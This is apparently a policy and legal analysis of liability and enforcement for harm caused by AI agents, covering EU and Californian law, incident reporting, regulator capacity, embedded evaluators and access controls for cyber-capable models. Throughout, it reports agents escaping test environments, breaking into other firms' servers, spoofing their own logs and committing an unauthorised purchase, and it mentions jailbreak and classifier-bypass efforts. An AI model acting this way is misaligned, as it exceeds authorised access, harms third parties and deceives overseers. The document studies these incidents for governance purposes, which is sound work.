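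A negligence claim normally requires harm that the defendant could have foreseen. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes this as an obstacle to suing users, because an agent may make hundreds of decisions after one prompt, but predicts that the obstacle will shrink as the dangers become better known. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses Anat Lior's argument that alignment failures are foreseeable as a class even when a particular failure is not. In Case B, the vendor couldn't have predicted a break-in at this firm, but since July 2026 it could hardly deny knowing that agents sometimes break in. Yao accepts that this helps to establish a duty of care. The argument doesn't settle how to divide the blame between the vendor and the retailer.

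Ramakrishnan wants courts to develop negligence law in two ways that would help in Case B and Case C. First, developers would owe a duty of care even for economic or emotional harm if their model behaved much like a person committing a serious wrong. Second, if a model did something closely analogous to a crime, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer had been careless, though the jury could still decide that the developer had taken reasonable care. An essay in Lawfare also argues that courts can allow negligence claims against AI developers without waiting for legislation.

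Liability of any kind, like a capability-based trigger, can discourage developers from investigating risks, because a plaintiff could use their findings against them. Ramakrishnan considers this problem serious enough that even the best liability rules would need to be combined with regulation that applies before harm occurs.

### The agent as an employee

Under vicarious liability, employers have to pay for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employers were careful. Lior, Mihailis Diamantis and Ryan Abbott have each proposed versions of this for AI, according to Ramakrishnan.

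The analogy depends on what counts as the agent's work. Ramakrishnan imagines a user who sends an agent to buy party supplies. During the task, the agent gets into an unrelated exchange with a stranger and defrauds them. If an employee did this, the employer would normally not be liable, because the fraud didn't serve the employer's purposes. In Case B, the break-in served the retailer's purposes by cutting the cloud bill, so the retailer would probably be liable.

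Yao instead compares what the agent did with what its user had authorised. In March 2026 the New York Times reported that Sebastian Heyneman had asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While Heyneman slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Yao asks whether the sponsorship was part of a plan that Heyneman shared or something the agent chose without consulting him. When an agent departs from its authorised task, Yao would turn to product liability as well as the rules on employees who do the same. The agent in Case B never told the employee about the break-in, so Yao's approach points towards liability for the vendor, while Ramakrishnan's account of the ordinary employment test points towards the retailer.

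Vicarious liability fits Case C better, at least when the agent is doing assigned work for its own developer. The victim would have to prove only that a human who did the same thing would have committed a wrong, not that the developer's staff were careless. But the developer of an open-weight model cannot be held vicariously liable for what the model does after someone else has downloaded it, because it no longer works for the developer.

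### Defective products

*Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) describes product liability as one of the most promising approaches to AI. Product liability has had little effect on software so far. According to Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, software has long had an implicit "liability wall", because most tort liability concerns harm in the physical world.

Ramakrishnan's main objection is that American product liability focuses on a product's design and its buyers. In one case, a victim sued the manufacturer of fertiliser that someone had turned into a weapon. The court dismissed the claim partly because the fertiliser was no less safe than a farmer would expect. The retailer in Case B is in the farmer's position because its agent worked and its bill went down, while the firm that was harmed never bought the agent.

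A focus on design also leaves out carelessness in how a company supervises a model. If a developer uses a separate internal model to monitor for misuse and it fails to detect an attack, a product liability claim might depend on whether the monitor was part of the product, even though the victim's injury is the same either way. A negligence claim would avoid that question.

In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) doubt that any single approach will work. They would use negligence, product liability, strict liability or new legislation, depending on the setting. That seems right for agents, because a defective consumer product and an escape from a test environment have little in common except that both involve AI.

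### The AI Act's roles and the many-hands problem

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of models, providers of AI systems, and deployers. In Case B, these might be the company that trained the model, the vendor, and the retailer. To manage risks, the vendor and the retailer need information from the model's developer.

Gardhouse and colleagues describe a "many-hands problem" in which responsibility, control and knowledge are spread across different parties, so the company with a duty may lack the means to fulfil it. For example, a deployer can't oversee an agent properly without the technical tools to monitor or override it. They cite American software companies that shifted risk onto end users who had little control over it.

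The Act has a larger gap in its coverage of companies that make the tools agents use. The software that let the retailer's agent manage remote machines might come from a business that provides neither a model nor an AI system, and the Act gives such businesses hardly any duties. It relies mainly on contracts to get information from them. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the EU's AI Office, or another central body, should start by pooling the information companies already have to report. This would help officials understand how agents interact, but it wouldn't give the retailer a way to stop its own agent.

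The Act also gives victims no right to sue. They have to rely on other laws.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The most important of these is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026, a date the EU corrected in May. Older products stay under the previous 1985 directive. Member states have until 9 December to pass national laws implementing the new one.

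Liability under the directive does not depend on fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect", which protects bystanders better than a test based on buyers' expectations. Under the preamble in the European Union's September 2024 text, software is a product even when customers only use it online, and AI system providers are manufacturers. The maker of a defective component, such as the model inside an agent, can be liable along with the agent's manufacturer, and the victim can claim the full amount from either. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim against the importer.

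None of this helps the firm whose machines the agent took over in Case B, because only human beings can claim. They can claim only for death, injury, damage to property that isn't used only for work, or the loss of data they don't use for work. Purely financial loss doesn't count. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about JPMorgan, which leaves the losses caused by its AI agent with the client. If the takeover also erased a family's photographs that the other firm was storing, the family could claim the recovery cost from the vendor. The retailer would normally not be liable under the directive, because it only used the agent.

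The directive does even less in Case C. The victims of the 2026 break-ins were organisations. A manufacturer can also defend itself by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service. "Putting into service" means a product's first commercial use in the EU, so an agent doing ordinary work in a developer's Paris office might count, but a safety test in California almost certainly would not.

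The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. The incidents of 2026 revived the subject. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal with Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, and says the debate now includes harm during testing. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wants a liability act that covers testing and development, which would address Case C. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replies that the AI Act is already a full rulebook, but this is a weak answer for victims because nobody can sue under it.

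Stanciuc also mentions OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's idea of a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. This framework would combine a capability-based trigger with liability for the developer.

### California's AB 316

California has taken a smaller step with *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the system acted autonomously. The law has no capability threshold and doesn't require the developer to have released the system, so it covers Case C as well as Case B. JD Supra's *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense* notes that the law applies even to a deployer that had little insight into how the model worked.

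The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". The prohibition doesn't make anyone liable, and defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it or that somebody else was more at fault. The retailer in Case B can't tell a court that the agent acted on its own, but it can still argue that no reasonable retailer would have expected a cost-cutting agent to break into another firm. That argument has nearly the same effect unless the plaintiff can show that such break-ins were known.

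AB 316 therefore leaves the vendor and the retailer free to blame each other. Suppose the agent worked through five sub-agents that the employee couldn't monitor. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that the developer shouldn't then escape liability by blaming the user for not stepping in, because the developer's own design prevented it. In Case A, by contrast, the criminal's malicious request could relieve the developer of responsibility for the theft, though a developer that had carelessly made its agent easy to exploit might still be partly liable.

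### A deployer that modifies the model

Suppose the retailer had retrained the agent to keep trying after a failure, and the retrained agent then broke in and erased the family's photographs. The retailer would probably have been the party best able to prevent this, since others may not have known about the change and the retailer could have tested the agent again before using it.

The Product Liability Directive broadly follows this reasoning. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and puts it into service becomes a manufacturer too. Unless other safety rules set a different threshold, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment didn't foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk. Retraining the agent for persistence could easily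 qualify, while entering passwords in its ordinary settings probably wouldn't. The retailer could escape liability by proving that the defect was in a part it hadn't changed, but that would be hard because retraining a neural network can affect almost any behaviour.

Liability also depends on where the retraining took place. If the retailer used the vendor's own fine-tuning service, the vendor arguably consented to the modification, which would then be within its control. The vendor would remain liable, and the retailer might not become a manufacturer. If the retailer instead retrained downloaded weights on its own computers, it would be much more likely to be liable. The directive also exempts free, open-source software supplied outside any business, so in some cases the family could claim only against the company that built an agent on such a model.

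The AI Act's rule on changes of purpose would not make the retailer a provider, because a more persistent cost-cutting agent still has the same purpose.

The family might also sue the original developer for negligence. Ramakrishnan is unsure whether victims should be able to sue a developer whose safeguards someone else removed, because such claims might make open-source development too expensive. But if the modifier is a business with $50,000, the victims may have nobody but the developer to collect from. The directive allows member states to set up compensation schemes for people in this position, preferably without public money, but doesn't require them to.

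## Detecting and proving a breach

To win damages for its photographs, the family would have to show that the retailer's agent erased them. A regulator that wants to fine the retailer or the vendor has to prove that the law's trigger applied and that the company broke a duty. The difficulty of proving that the trigger applied depends on whether it is based on intent or capability.

| Trigger | Main evidence | When it is available | What can go wrong |
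|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Instructions, agent logs, messages, an identified person | Usually after harm | Logs are missing or false, or the user is anonymous |
| Use | Contracts, settings, records of what the system did | Once someone uses the system | There are too many users to check |
| Capability | The model, test results, training records | Before harm | The developer holds all the evidence, or is abroad |
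| Entity | Accounts | Every year | The company is private or foreign, or mixes research with other costs |

### Instructions, logs and a person

In Case A, a prosecutor needs the criminal's instructions, the agent's log and something that links the account to a person. The provider may have deleted the log, and the criminal may have paid with a stolen card. If the criminal ran an open-weight model at home, no provider ever had a log. Missing records also hurt innocent people. In Case B, the employee asked only for a lower bill, and the record of that instruction is their best defence.

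Agents can also falsify logs. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* notes that the Hugging Face incident involved roughly 1,200 agents, about 700 of which took part in the attack, and that some spoofed their own transcripts. Investigators therefore need records that an agent can't alter, such as the victim's server logs. The institute also proposes amending California's SB 53 to make developers keep evidence of an incident for five years and maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. Detection matters because a company that never notices a break-in won't know which records to keep.

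In Case C, complete logs would show what the agent did but not what the company's staff knew. The Institute for Law & AI thinks there is a "colorable argument" that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers such incidents. It wants prosecutors to test that argument and Congress to extend the Act to developers and deployers who recklessly cause a break-in through an agent. Prosecutors would then look for ignored alarms and internal warnings as evidence of recklessness. OpenAI published a list of its own ignored alarms and warnings after the Hugging Face break-in, but a company that expected to be prosecuted might not publish one.

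### Models, test records and accounts

A regulator needs access to the model to enforce a capability-based trigger, but it doesn't have to identify a user or wait for harm. It can buy access to a commercial model like any customer, though it will then be testing the model with its safeguards on. It can test an unreleased model only if the developer cooperates or is legally compelled to. A breach is easiest to prove for an open-weight model, since anyone can download and test it, but it is also hardest to remedy because no authority can recall the copies.

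Suppose a developer tests a model in March and reports that it can't break into well-defended networks. In September, outsiders attach a better scaffold and find that it can. Their result doesn't show that the developer tested badly in March. To prove that it did, the regulator would need records of the March test, including the scaffold, the computing budget and the failed runs. A law with a capability-based trigger should therefore require developers to keep such records.

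Under an entity-based trigger, a regulator can use a company's accounts to prove that the law covers it, and accounts are much simpler evidence. An official can check revenue without knowing anything about AI, although research spending is harder to separate from the cost of serving customers. But to prove that the company failed to contain its agents properly, the regulator needs the same internal records as under a capability-based law.

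### The Commission's powers and first inquiries

The EU's rules for general-purpose models are the most advanced test of whether a regulator can get this evidence. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover (Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It can also interview a company's staff or bar the company from the EU market, according to McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*.

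The European Commission relies partly on what developers have to tell it, and doesn't approve models before release. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, a developer notifies the AI Office when it expects a model in training to cross the systemic-risk threshold, then submits a safety framework under the code of practice, and by release supplies a report on the model's tests and safeguards. Whistleblowers can use the Commission's confidential reporting tool, and a scientific panel of 60 independent experts can alert the AI Office to systemic risks. The Commission called a special meeting of the panel on 9 October to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of models.

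By then the AI Office was looking into the break-ins at Hugging Face and at the organisations that Anthropic's models had entered. OpenAI and Anthropic had both volunteered documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the office's first requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

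On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission had also asked whether the breaches affected any EU-based organisations. Four months after getting its powers, it was still collecting basic facts about incidents that the companies had made public in July.

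### The research exemption

According to MLex (2026), the AI Act exempts "research, testing and development" of models that have not yet been placed on the market or put into service. Some lawyers think this exemption puts the hacking tests outside the Commission's authority, and some lawmakers ask whether the Act needs updating.

One possible answer for the Commission is that the exemption ends at release. OpenAI publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its two models in the Hugging Face incident, on 9 July, after the incident began but before the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems. The Institute for Law & AI calls it "a rather technical question" whether that model was on the market in time. It argues that if Sol brings the incident under the Act, OpenAI's report must also cover the internal model that did most of the damage, even though OpenAI never intended to release it. In Anthropic's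 case, the answer may depend on whether each model was already on sale when its test took place.

According to the Institute for Law & AI, other authors make a broader argument that the Act's duties already apply while a company is developing a model it means to sell in the EU, although the Commission can't enforce them until release. The Act's preamble supports this argument because it says that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations. But a preamble guides interpretation and can't override an exemption in the Act itself. Bloomberg's sources suggested a third approach, treating the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

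The exemption does not apply to testing "in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. This definition describes a planned trial rather than an agent's escape onto the internet, even though an escaped agent is acting in the real world.

The Commission therefore has a reasonable case when a released model was involved and a weak one when every model involved was internal, which is the clearest example of Case C. The companies could also object to fines for anything they did before 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to fine them.

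### What counts as a serious incident

Regulators can't investigate an incident they don't know about. Providers of models with systemic risk must report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act took its definition from the rules for AI systems, which legislators wrote before they added general-purpose models. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to:

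- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

According to the Institute for Law & AI, only harm to property could plausibly cover the Hugging Face break-in, and "property" here seems to mean physical objects. If so, OpenAI had no duty to report that agents had broken into another company's servers.

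The Commission's guidelines avoid this result by counting serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model". Their examples include a model that copies its own parameters out of a secure environment, which suggests that the model can be the attacker as well as the target. The code of practice uses similar wording. Neither document binds a court, but the Commission is the only enforcer of these rules, so a developer takes a considerable risk by ignoring its interpretation.

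OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office. It didn't report the RubyGems incident, and it hasn't said whether it reported the Australian one. The legal duty to report is unclear, which may explain this, and OpenAI may not have known about the RubyGems packages at first. A regulator that relied on these reports would have known about the Hugging Face break-in, which the victim had already made public, but not about the RubyGems incident, whose source remained unknown for months.

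The reporting duty also applies only if the developer can establish a causal link between its model and the harm. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that this is hard with agents, because the harm may come from the model, tools and settings together, and different companies may hold the records. In Case B, the model's developer might not know that the retailer's agent was using its model when the break-in occurred.

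Governor Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26 asks California agencies to recommend changes to SB 53 that would cover losses of control like the Hugging Face incident. The Institute for Law & AI proposes a list of events that developers would have to report whether or not anyone was harmed, such as a model carrying out an autonomous cyberattack or getting around its developer's controls. These events are easier to verify than SB 53's test of whether deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The institute would also apply the reporting duty to developers rather than to particular models, so an incident would count even if the model was trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. It would let the state compel records and testimony, whereas SB 53 currently requires little more than the date, the reason the incident qualifies and a "short and plain" description.

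A stricter duty gives companies more reason to avoid discovering incidents, much as a threshold based on test results gives them a reason not to test. Aviation regulators address this by protecting people from sanctions when they report incidents. The EU could take a milder approach and treat companies that report everything as acting in good faith. That seems sensible for near misses, but full immunity for a major break-in would let a careless developer avoid a fine just by reporting it.

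### Staff and pay at the AI Office

The AI Office had about 125 staff in late 2025, when its goal was 140. In a 2026 parliamentary reply, Virkkunen said it had more than 140, with over 40 in the AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Press reports counted slightly fewer people on the team at the start of enforcement, either 36 or 38, though McNeil describes the 38 as additional staff.

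The independent experts who led the drafting of the code of practice wanted 100 people in the safety unit and 200 working on the Act as a whole. The unit has about 40% of the staff they asked for. In September 2026, eight think tanks called for an increase to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). Axel Voss, a German MEP from the Commission president's party, said enforcement is "not on the level" he would like (Uuk, 2026, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

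Hiring is difficult because the pay is low. Gardhouse and colleagues compare base salaries for technical roles, converted to US dollars:

| Employer | Base salary |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000–109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | $126,000–175,000 |
| METR | $200,000–340,000 |
| Leading AI companies' European offices | $241,000–422,000, with some above $724,000 |

METR's lowest salary is nearly double the AI Office's highest. No government can match what the companies pay, but the British institute, a public body, pays more than the EU does. The institute also has priority access to national supercomputers, while the AI Office has no clear source of the computing power it needs to test frontier models. In July Virkkunen announced a call to build up the EU's evaluation capacity, which should be operational by 2027 (Virkkunen, in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the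 Action plan on Cybersecurity*).

The Commission's capacity to detect and prove breaches affects deterrence as much as the size of the fine does. Suppose a company has yearly sales of €40 billion and therefore faces a maximum fine of €1.2 billion. If the Commission has a 5% chance of discovering and proving a breach, the company expects to lose at most €60 million. A company that cared only about fines wouldn't spend €100 million on containment to avoid that loss. At a 10% chance, the expected loss from the maximum fine is €120 million, which is more than the containment would cost. Once the fine reaches the Act's cap, the Commission can raise the expected penalty only by getting better at finding and proving breaches.

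### Evaluators inside the companies

Private evaluators could supply some of the missing expertise. Anthropic announced in October that a team from METR had employee-like access, so that it could examine material that would be commercially sensitive or useful to attackers if published (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The six METR employees have company equipment, desks and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require some sensitive findings to be redacted (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

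OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) followed in November and named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Delays matter to a regulator because a finding about an unsafe test is most useful before the next test.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR has too few people, it is too close to the companies, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Anthropic's power to revoke METR's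 authority seems the most serious objection, because a bank can't ask its supervisors to leave if they offend it.

These evaluators' reports can still help a regulator decide what to ask for, because six people inside a company will learn things that an official reading documents in Brussels won't. The evidence in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* includes five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark each conclusion that depends on non-public evidence, and the Commission could then demand that evidence from Anthropic under its own powers.

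The public can check some evaluations much more fully than others. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Anthropic redacted far more from METR's October study of the company's research pace. The pilot covered only one month, and the RubyGems incident came two months after it ended, which is an argument for keeping evaluators in place.

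A published conclusion with the evidence removed would be weak proof in court. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, says that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Regulators especially need tests they can repeat. Under the AI Act, the Commission can avoid this problem by appointing independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, and the company couldn't withdraw their access. Placing six evaluators at each of ten frontier companies would take 60 people, more than the AI Office's whole safety unit.

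### Millions of users

The police and courts already enforce rules about uses. Victims report crimes, and investigators can prove that someone used a model to steal without understanding how it works. But agents make this kind of enforcement harder too. A European Parliament briefing summarised by Uuk explains that AI lets some criminals distance themselves from their acts, which makes it harder to link them to a crime. Some systems also cause harm without direct human input.

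Investigating every break-in would also take many people. Suppose ten million people use agents and one in 10,000 has an agent that breaks into something each year. If each of those 1,000 break-ins takes 200 hours to investigate, the work would occupy about 120 full-time investigators, and in cases like Case B they would often find nobody with a guilty mind. Police forces have many more people than the AI Office, but few of them can reconstruct what an agent did, and the victim, the user and the provider may be in three different countries.

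An enforcer that concentrates on ten developers has fewer places to look, but a single mistake has wider consequences. If a developer hides a dangerous tendency in its agent, the regulator misses it in every copy, whereas a user who hides evidence escapes punishment for one crime.

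## Rules that combine capability with purpose

A regulator can miss a dangerous model and the police can miss a guilty user, so a legislature may not want to rely on one trigger alone. It can combine them in three ways:

- A *joint rule* applies only if the system is dangerous and a person has a bad purpose. An example would be a longer sentence for a thief who uses an agent that can break into well-defended networks.
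- An *alternative rule* applies if either of those things is true.
- A *two-stage rule* uses capability to impose preventive duties, such as testing and containment, and uses intent to decide whom to punish later. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, with prison only for wilful breaches, work this way.

### How each combination changes coverage

Suppose 1,000 agents are in use, and 20 of them will cause serious harm. A capability test picks out 200 agents, including 16 of the harmful ones. Investigators find signs of a bad purpose behind 30 of the 1,000, including 10 of the harmful ones. Twelve agents are in both groups, and nine of those are harmful.

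| Rule | Agents covered | Harmful, covered | Harmless, covered | Harmful, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability alone | 200 | 16 | 184 | 4 |
| Purpose alone | 30 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Joint | 12 | 9 | 3 | 11 |
| Alternative | 218 | 17 | 201 | 3 |

The joint rule covers very few harmless agents but misses more than half of the harmful ones. The alternative rule misses only three harmful agents but covers 201 harmless ones. Different numbers would change the size of these effects but not their direction, because a joint rule can never cover more agents than either trigger does alone.

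Joint rules, which require proof of both capability and purpose, are also harder to enforce than alternative rules, which require proof of either. If a prosecutor has a 70% chance of proving each fact, and the two are independent, the chance of proving both is 49%, while the chance of proving at least one is 91%. A joint rule therefore suits severe punishments, where covering an innocent person is the worst mistake, and an alternative rule suits light duties such as reporting.

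A two-stage rule covers the same 218 agents as the alternative rule but treats them differently. If the preventive duty is to keep a secure log at $1,000 per agent, the owners of the 184 harmless but capable agents pay $184,000 in total, and nobody risks prison for running one. For seven of the harmful agents, the rule requires precautions, but there is nobody it can punish.

### Project Glasswing and Claude Fable 5

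AI companies already combine capability with identity and purpose when they decide who can use their strongest models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, in April 2026 the company gave Claude Mythos Preview to 11 outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to over 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. They could use it for defensive security work. Anthropic restricted the model because of its capability, then made exceptions based on each organisation's identity and purpose. The Model Penal Code's weapons ban works similarly, since the owner has to provide the innocent explanation.

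On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5, with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, went to the Glasswing partners. Claude Fable 5 went to everyone, with classifiers (separate AI systems) that check for risky requests. If a classifier flags a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a rival model, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is told. Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions.

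Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers overbroad so that it could release Fable 5 sooner. It sent most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model. A weaker answer inconveniences a harmless user less than a refusal would, so Anthropic could accept more false alarms.

Classifiers also look at what the model is doing, not only who is asking. In Case B, a classifier might flag the agent's attack code even though the employee had asked only for a lower bill. It is less certain that flagging the code would stop the break-in, because the other firm's machines were poorly protected and a weaker model might also get in.

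Anthropic itself decided when the safeguards were good enough. When it expanded Glasswing in early June, it said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards robust enough for a general release. About a week later it said its safeguards were ready. It had some evidence, since outsiders had spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a prompt that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, without finding one, though the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test.

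### Restriction by nationality

On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from both versions. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both versions for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic later found that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

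Nationality is a poor proxy for purpose. If Anthropic had been able to apply the order exactly, it would have cut off access for a French hospital's security team but not for an American criminal.

The government let the more dangerous version, Mythos 5, return first, clearing it for a group of American organisations on 26 June while Fable 5 stayed restricted (Constantin (2026), in *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*). Fable 5 came back on 1 July. This order makes sense if officials trusted the chosen organisations more than the safeguards. Fatimah (2026), in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, reported that there were more than 100 of these organisations, but that it was unclear at the time which companies would be among them.

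Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique over 99% of the time. It flags harmless coding requests more often than the old one did.

### Who gets access, and on what evidence

Anthropic now has a formal application process with three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms as of late 2026.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Main evidence | Who decides |
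|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Individuals and organisations | Photo ID or business registration, and a description of the work | Anthropic, usually within two days |
| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Accreditation, staff certificates or past test reports, depending on the applicant | Anthropic, with a target of two weeks |
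| Specialized | Attack tests on systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authority to test such systems, and work that the Red Team tier blocks | Anthropic, in collaboration with the US government |

Most of this evidence shows who the applicant is and how competent they are. It is a much weaker guide to their purpose, and a criminal employed by a reputable testing firm could pass every check. Anthropic prohibits requests with "stated malicious intent" in all three tiers, but this stops only attackers who state their intent, so Anthropic also keeps most customers' data to monitor for misuse.

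OpenAI started a comparable programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Users could verify themselves with a photo of a government ID (Willison, 2026). In April, *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (Axios, 2026) contrasted the programme's wider access with Anthropic's short list. OpenAI later divided the programme into Daybreak Blue, for defensive work on general models, and Daybreak Red, which allows offensive testing with a specialised model (The Stack). OpenAI at first released its newest security model, GPT-6 Cyber, to only a small number of approved customers, according to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026).

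OpenAI reviews applications by considering identity, risk, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last factor probably favours established firms. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the company also trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. Such training addresses the risk of an agent going outside that scope on its own, which checks on customers can't. In the July incidents, the agents left their test environments without any customer's help.

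Some honest people can't get access. Independent researchers can't apply for Anthropic's Red Team tier, and a small testing firm without an accreditation or similar credential must have been in business for at least a year. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, and it considers whether someone could compel an applicant to hand over access. People can also lose access by mistake. OpenAI apologised for an error that disrupted users' access and told them that reapplying would not guarantee getting it back. In the OpenAI forum post *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, a user reports losing approved access this way and then failing the new check.

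Anthropic has reduced its reliance on judgements about purpose by limiting how customers can use a model. Since August, business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their own code and suggest patches, but they can't give the model instructions (Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026)). A customer who lies about their purpose therefore can't make the scanner write an attack. It still matters whether they own the code, because an attacker could use a list of flaws in someone else's software.

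### Rules about what an agent may do

Legislators could also regulate an agent's permissions directly. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose three tiers of access, for learning, exploration and frontier work. They rate each system on four scales, and the highest rating decides the tier:

$$T = \max(T_{\text{capability}},\ T_{\text{autonomy}},\ T_{\text{domain}},\ T_{\text{usage}})$$

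A stated purpose can raise a system's tier but can't lower it. A homework tutor built on a frontier model therefore belongs in the top tier, which is open only to vetted organisations. This stops people from evading the rule by relabelling a product but, like an alternative rule, it covers too much. The agent in Case B acts for long periods with authority over outside systems, which pushes it towards the top tier even if its model is mediocre. A shop might then need vetting to run a cost-cutting agent.

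Boddy and Joseph would base their stricter agency limits for sensitive fields on a common scheme such as the AI Act's risk categories. A very capable system could then operate in a sensitive field if its developer reduced its agency.

*ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a robotics proposal from the company Wybe Labs, takes a narrower approach. It argues that showing a robot can do a task doesn't give it permission to do so. Each permission would cover one robot, one type of task and one site. A robot might need 400 supervised hours with at most 0.25 interventions per 100 hours (one in total) before it is given more autonomy in a care home. Eide and Holt say they have not validated these figures. A similar permission for the retailer's agent would cover only the retailer's own cloud account, so using another firm's machines would break the rule regardless of what anyone intended.

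Goemans and colleagues would add duties at several levels:

- Companies that build a much more capable system on somebody else's model would test it themselves, while the makers of ordinary apps would not. The difficulty is finding the few that matter among thousands.
- Agents would have access boundaries and unique IDs. An ID might have told RubyGems within hours whose agents were uploading packages. It wouldn't help if an agent used stolen credentials or someone removed the ID.
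- Cloud providers would watch for misuse. Suppose 1% of a million accounts trigger a filter for dangerous content and 1% show a spike in computing. If the two were unrelated, only 100 accounts would do both.

The two signals are related in practice, because security researchers write exploits and also run long searches. Goemans and colleagues would therefore let a provider inspect an account's logs when both signals appear, unless the activity fits the legitimate purposes of a verified user. This joint rule for surveillance limits how many innocent customers lose their privacy. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that privacy law may not allow these inspections and that harmful jobs may not use enough computing to stand out.

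### Cases A to D under each rule

For the comparison below, the intent-based rule is criminal law, extended to people who recklessly let an agent break into a network. The capability-based rule requires developers to contain and monitor any model that tests show can break into well-defended networks. The entity-based rule puts the same duties on companies that spend over $1 billion a year on AI development, whatever their models can do. The two-stage rule combines the capability-based duties with the criminal law.

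| Case | Intent-based | Capability-based | Entity-based | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
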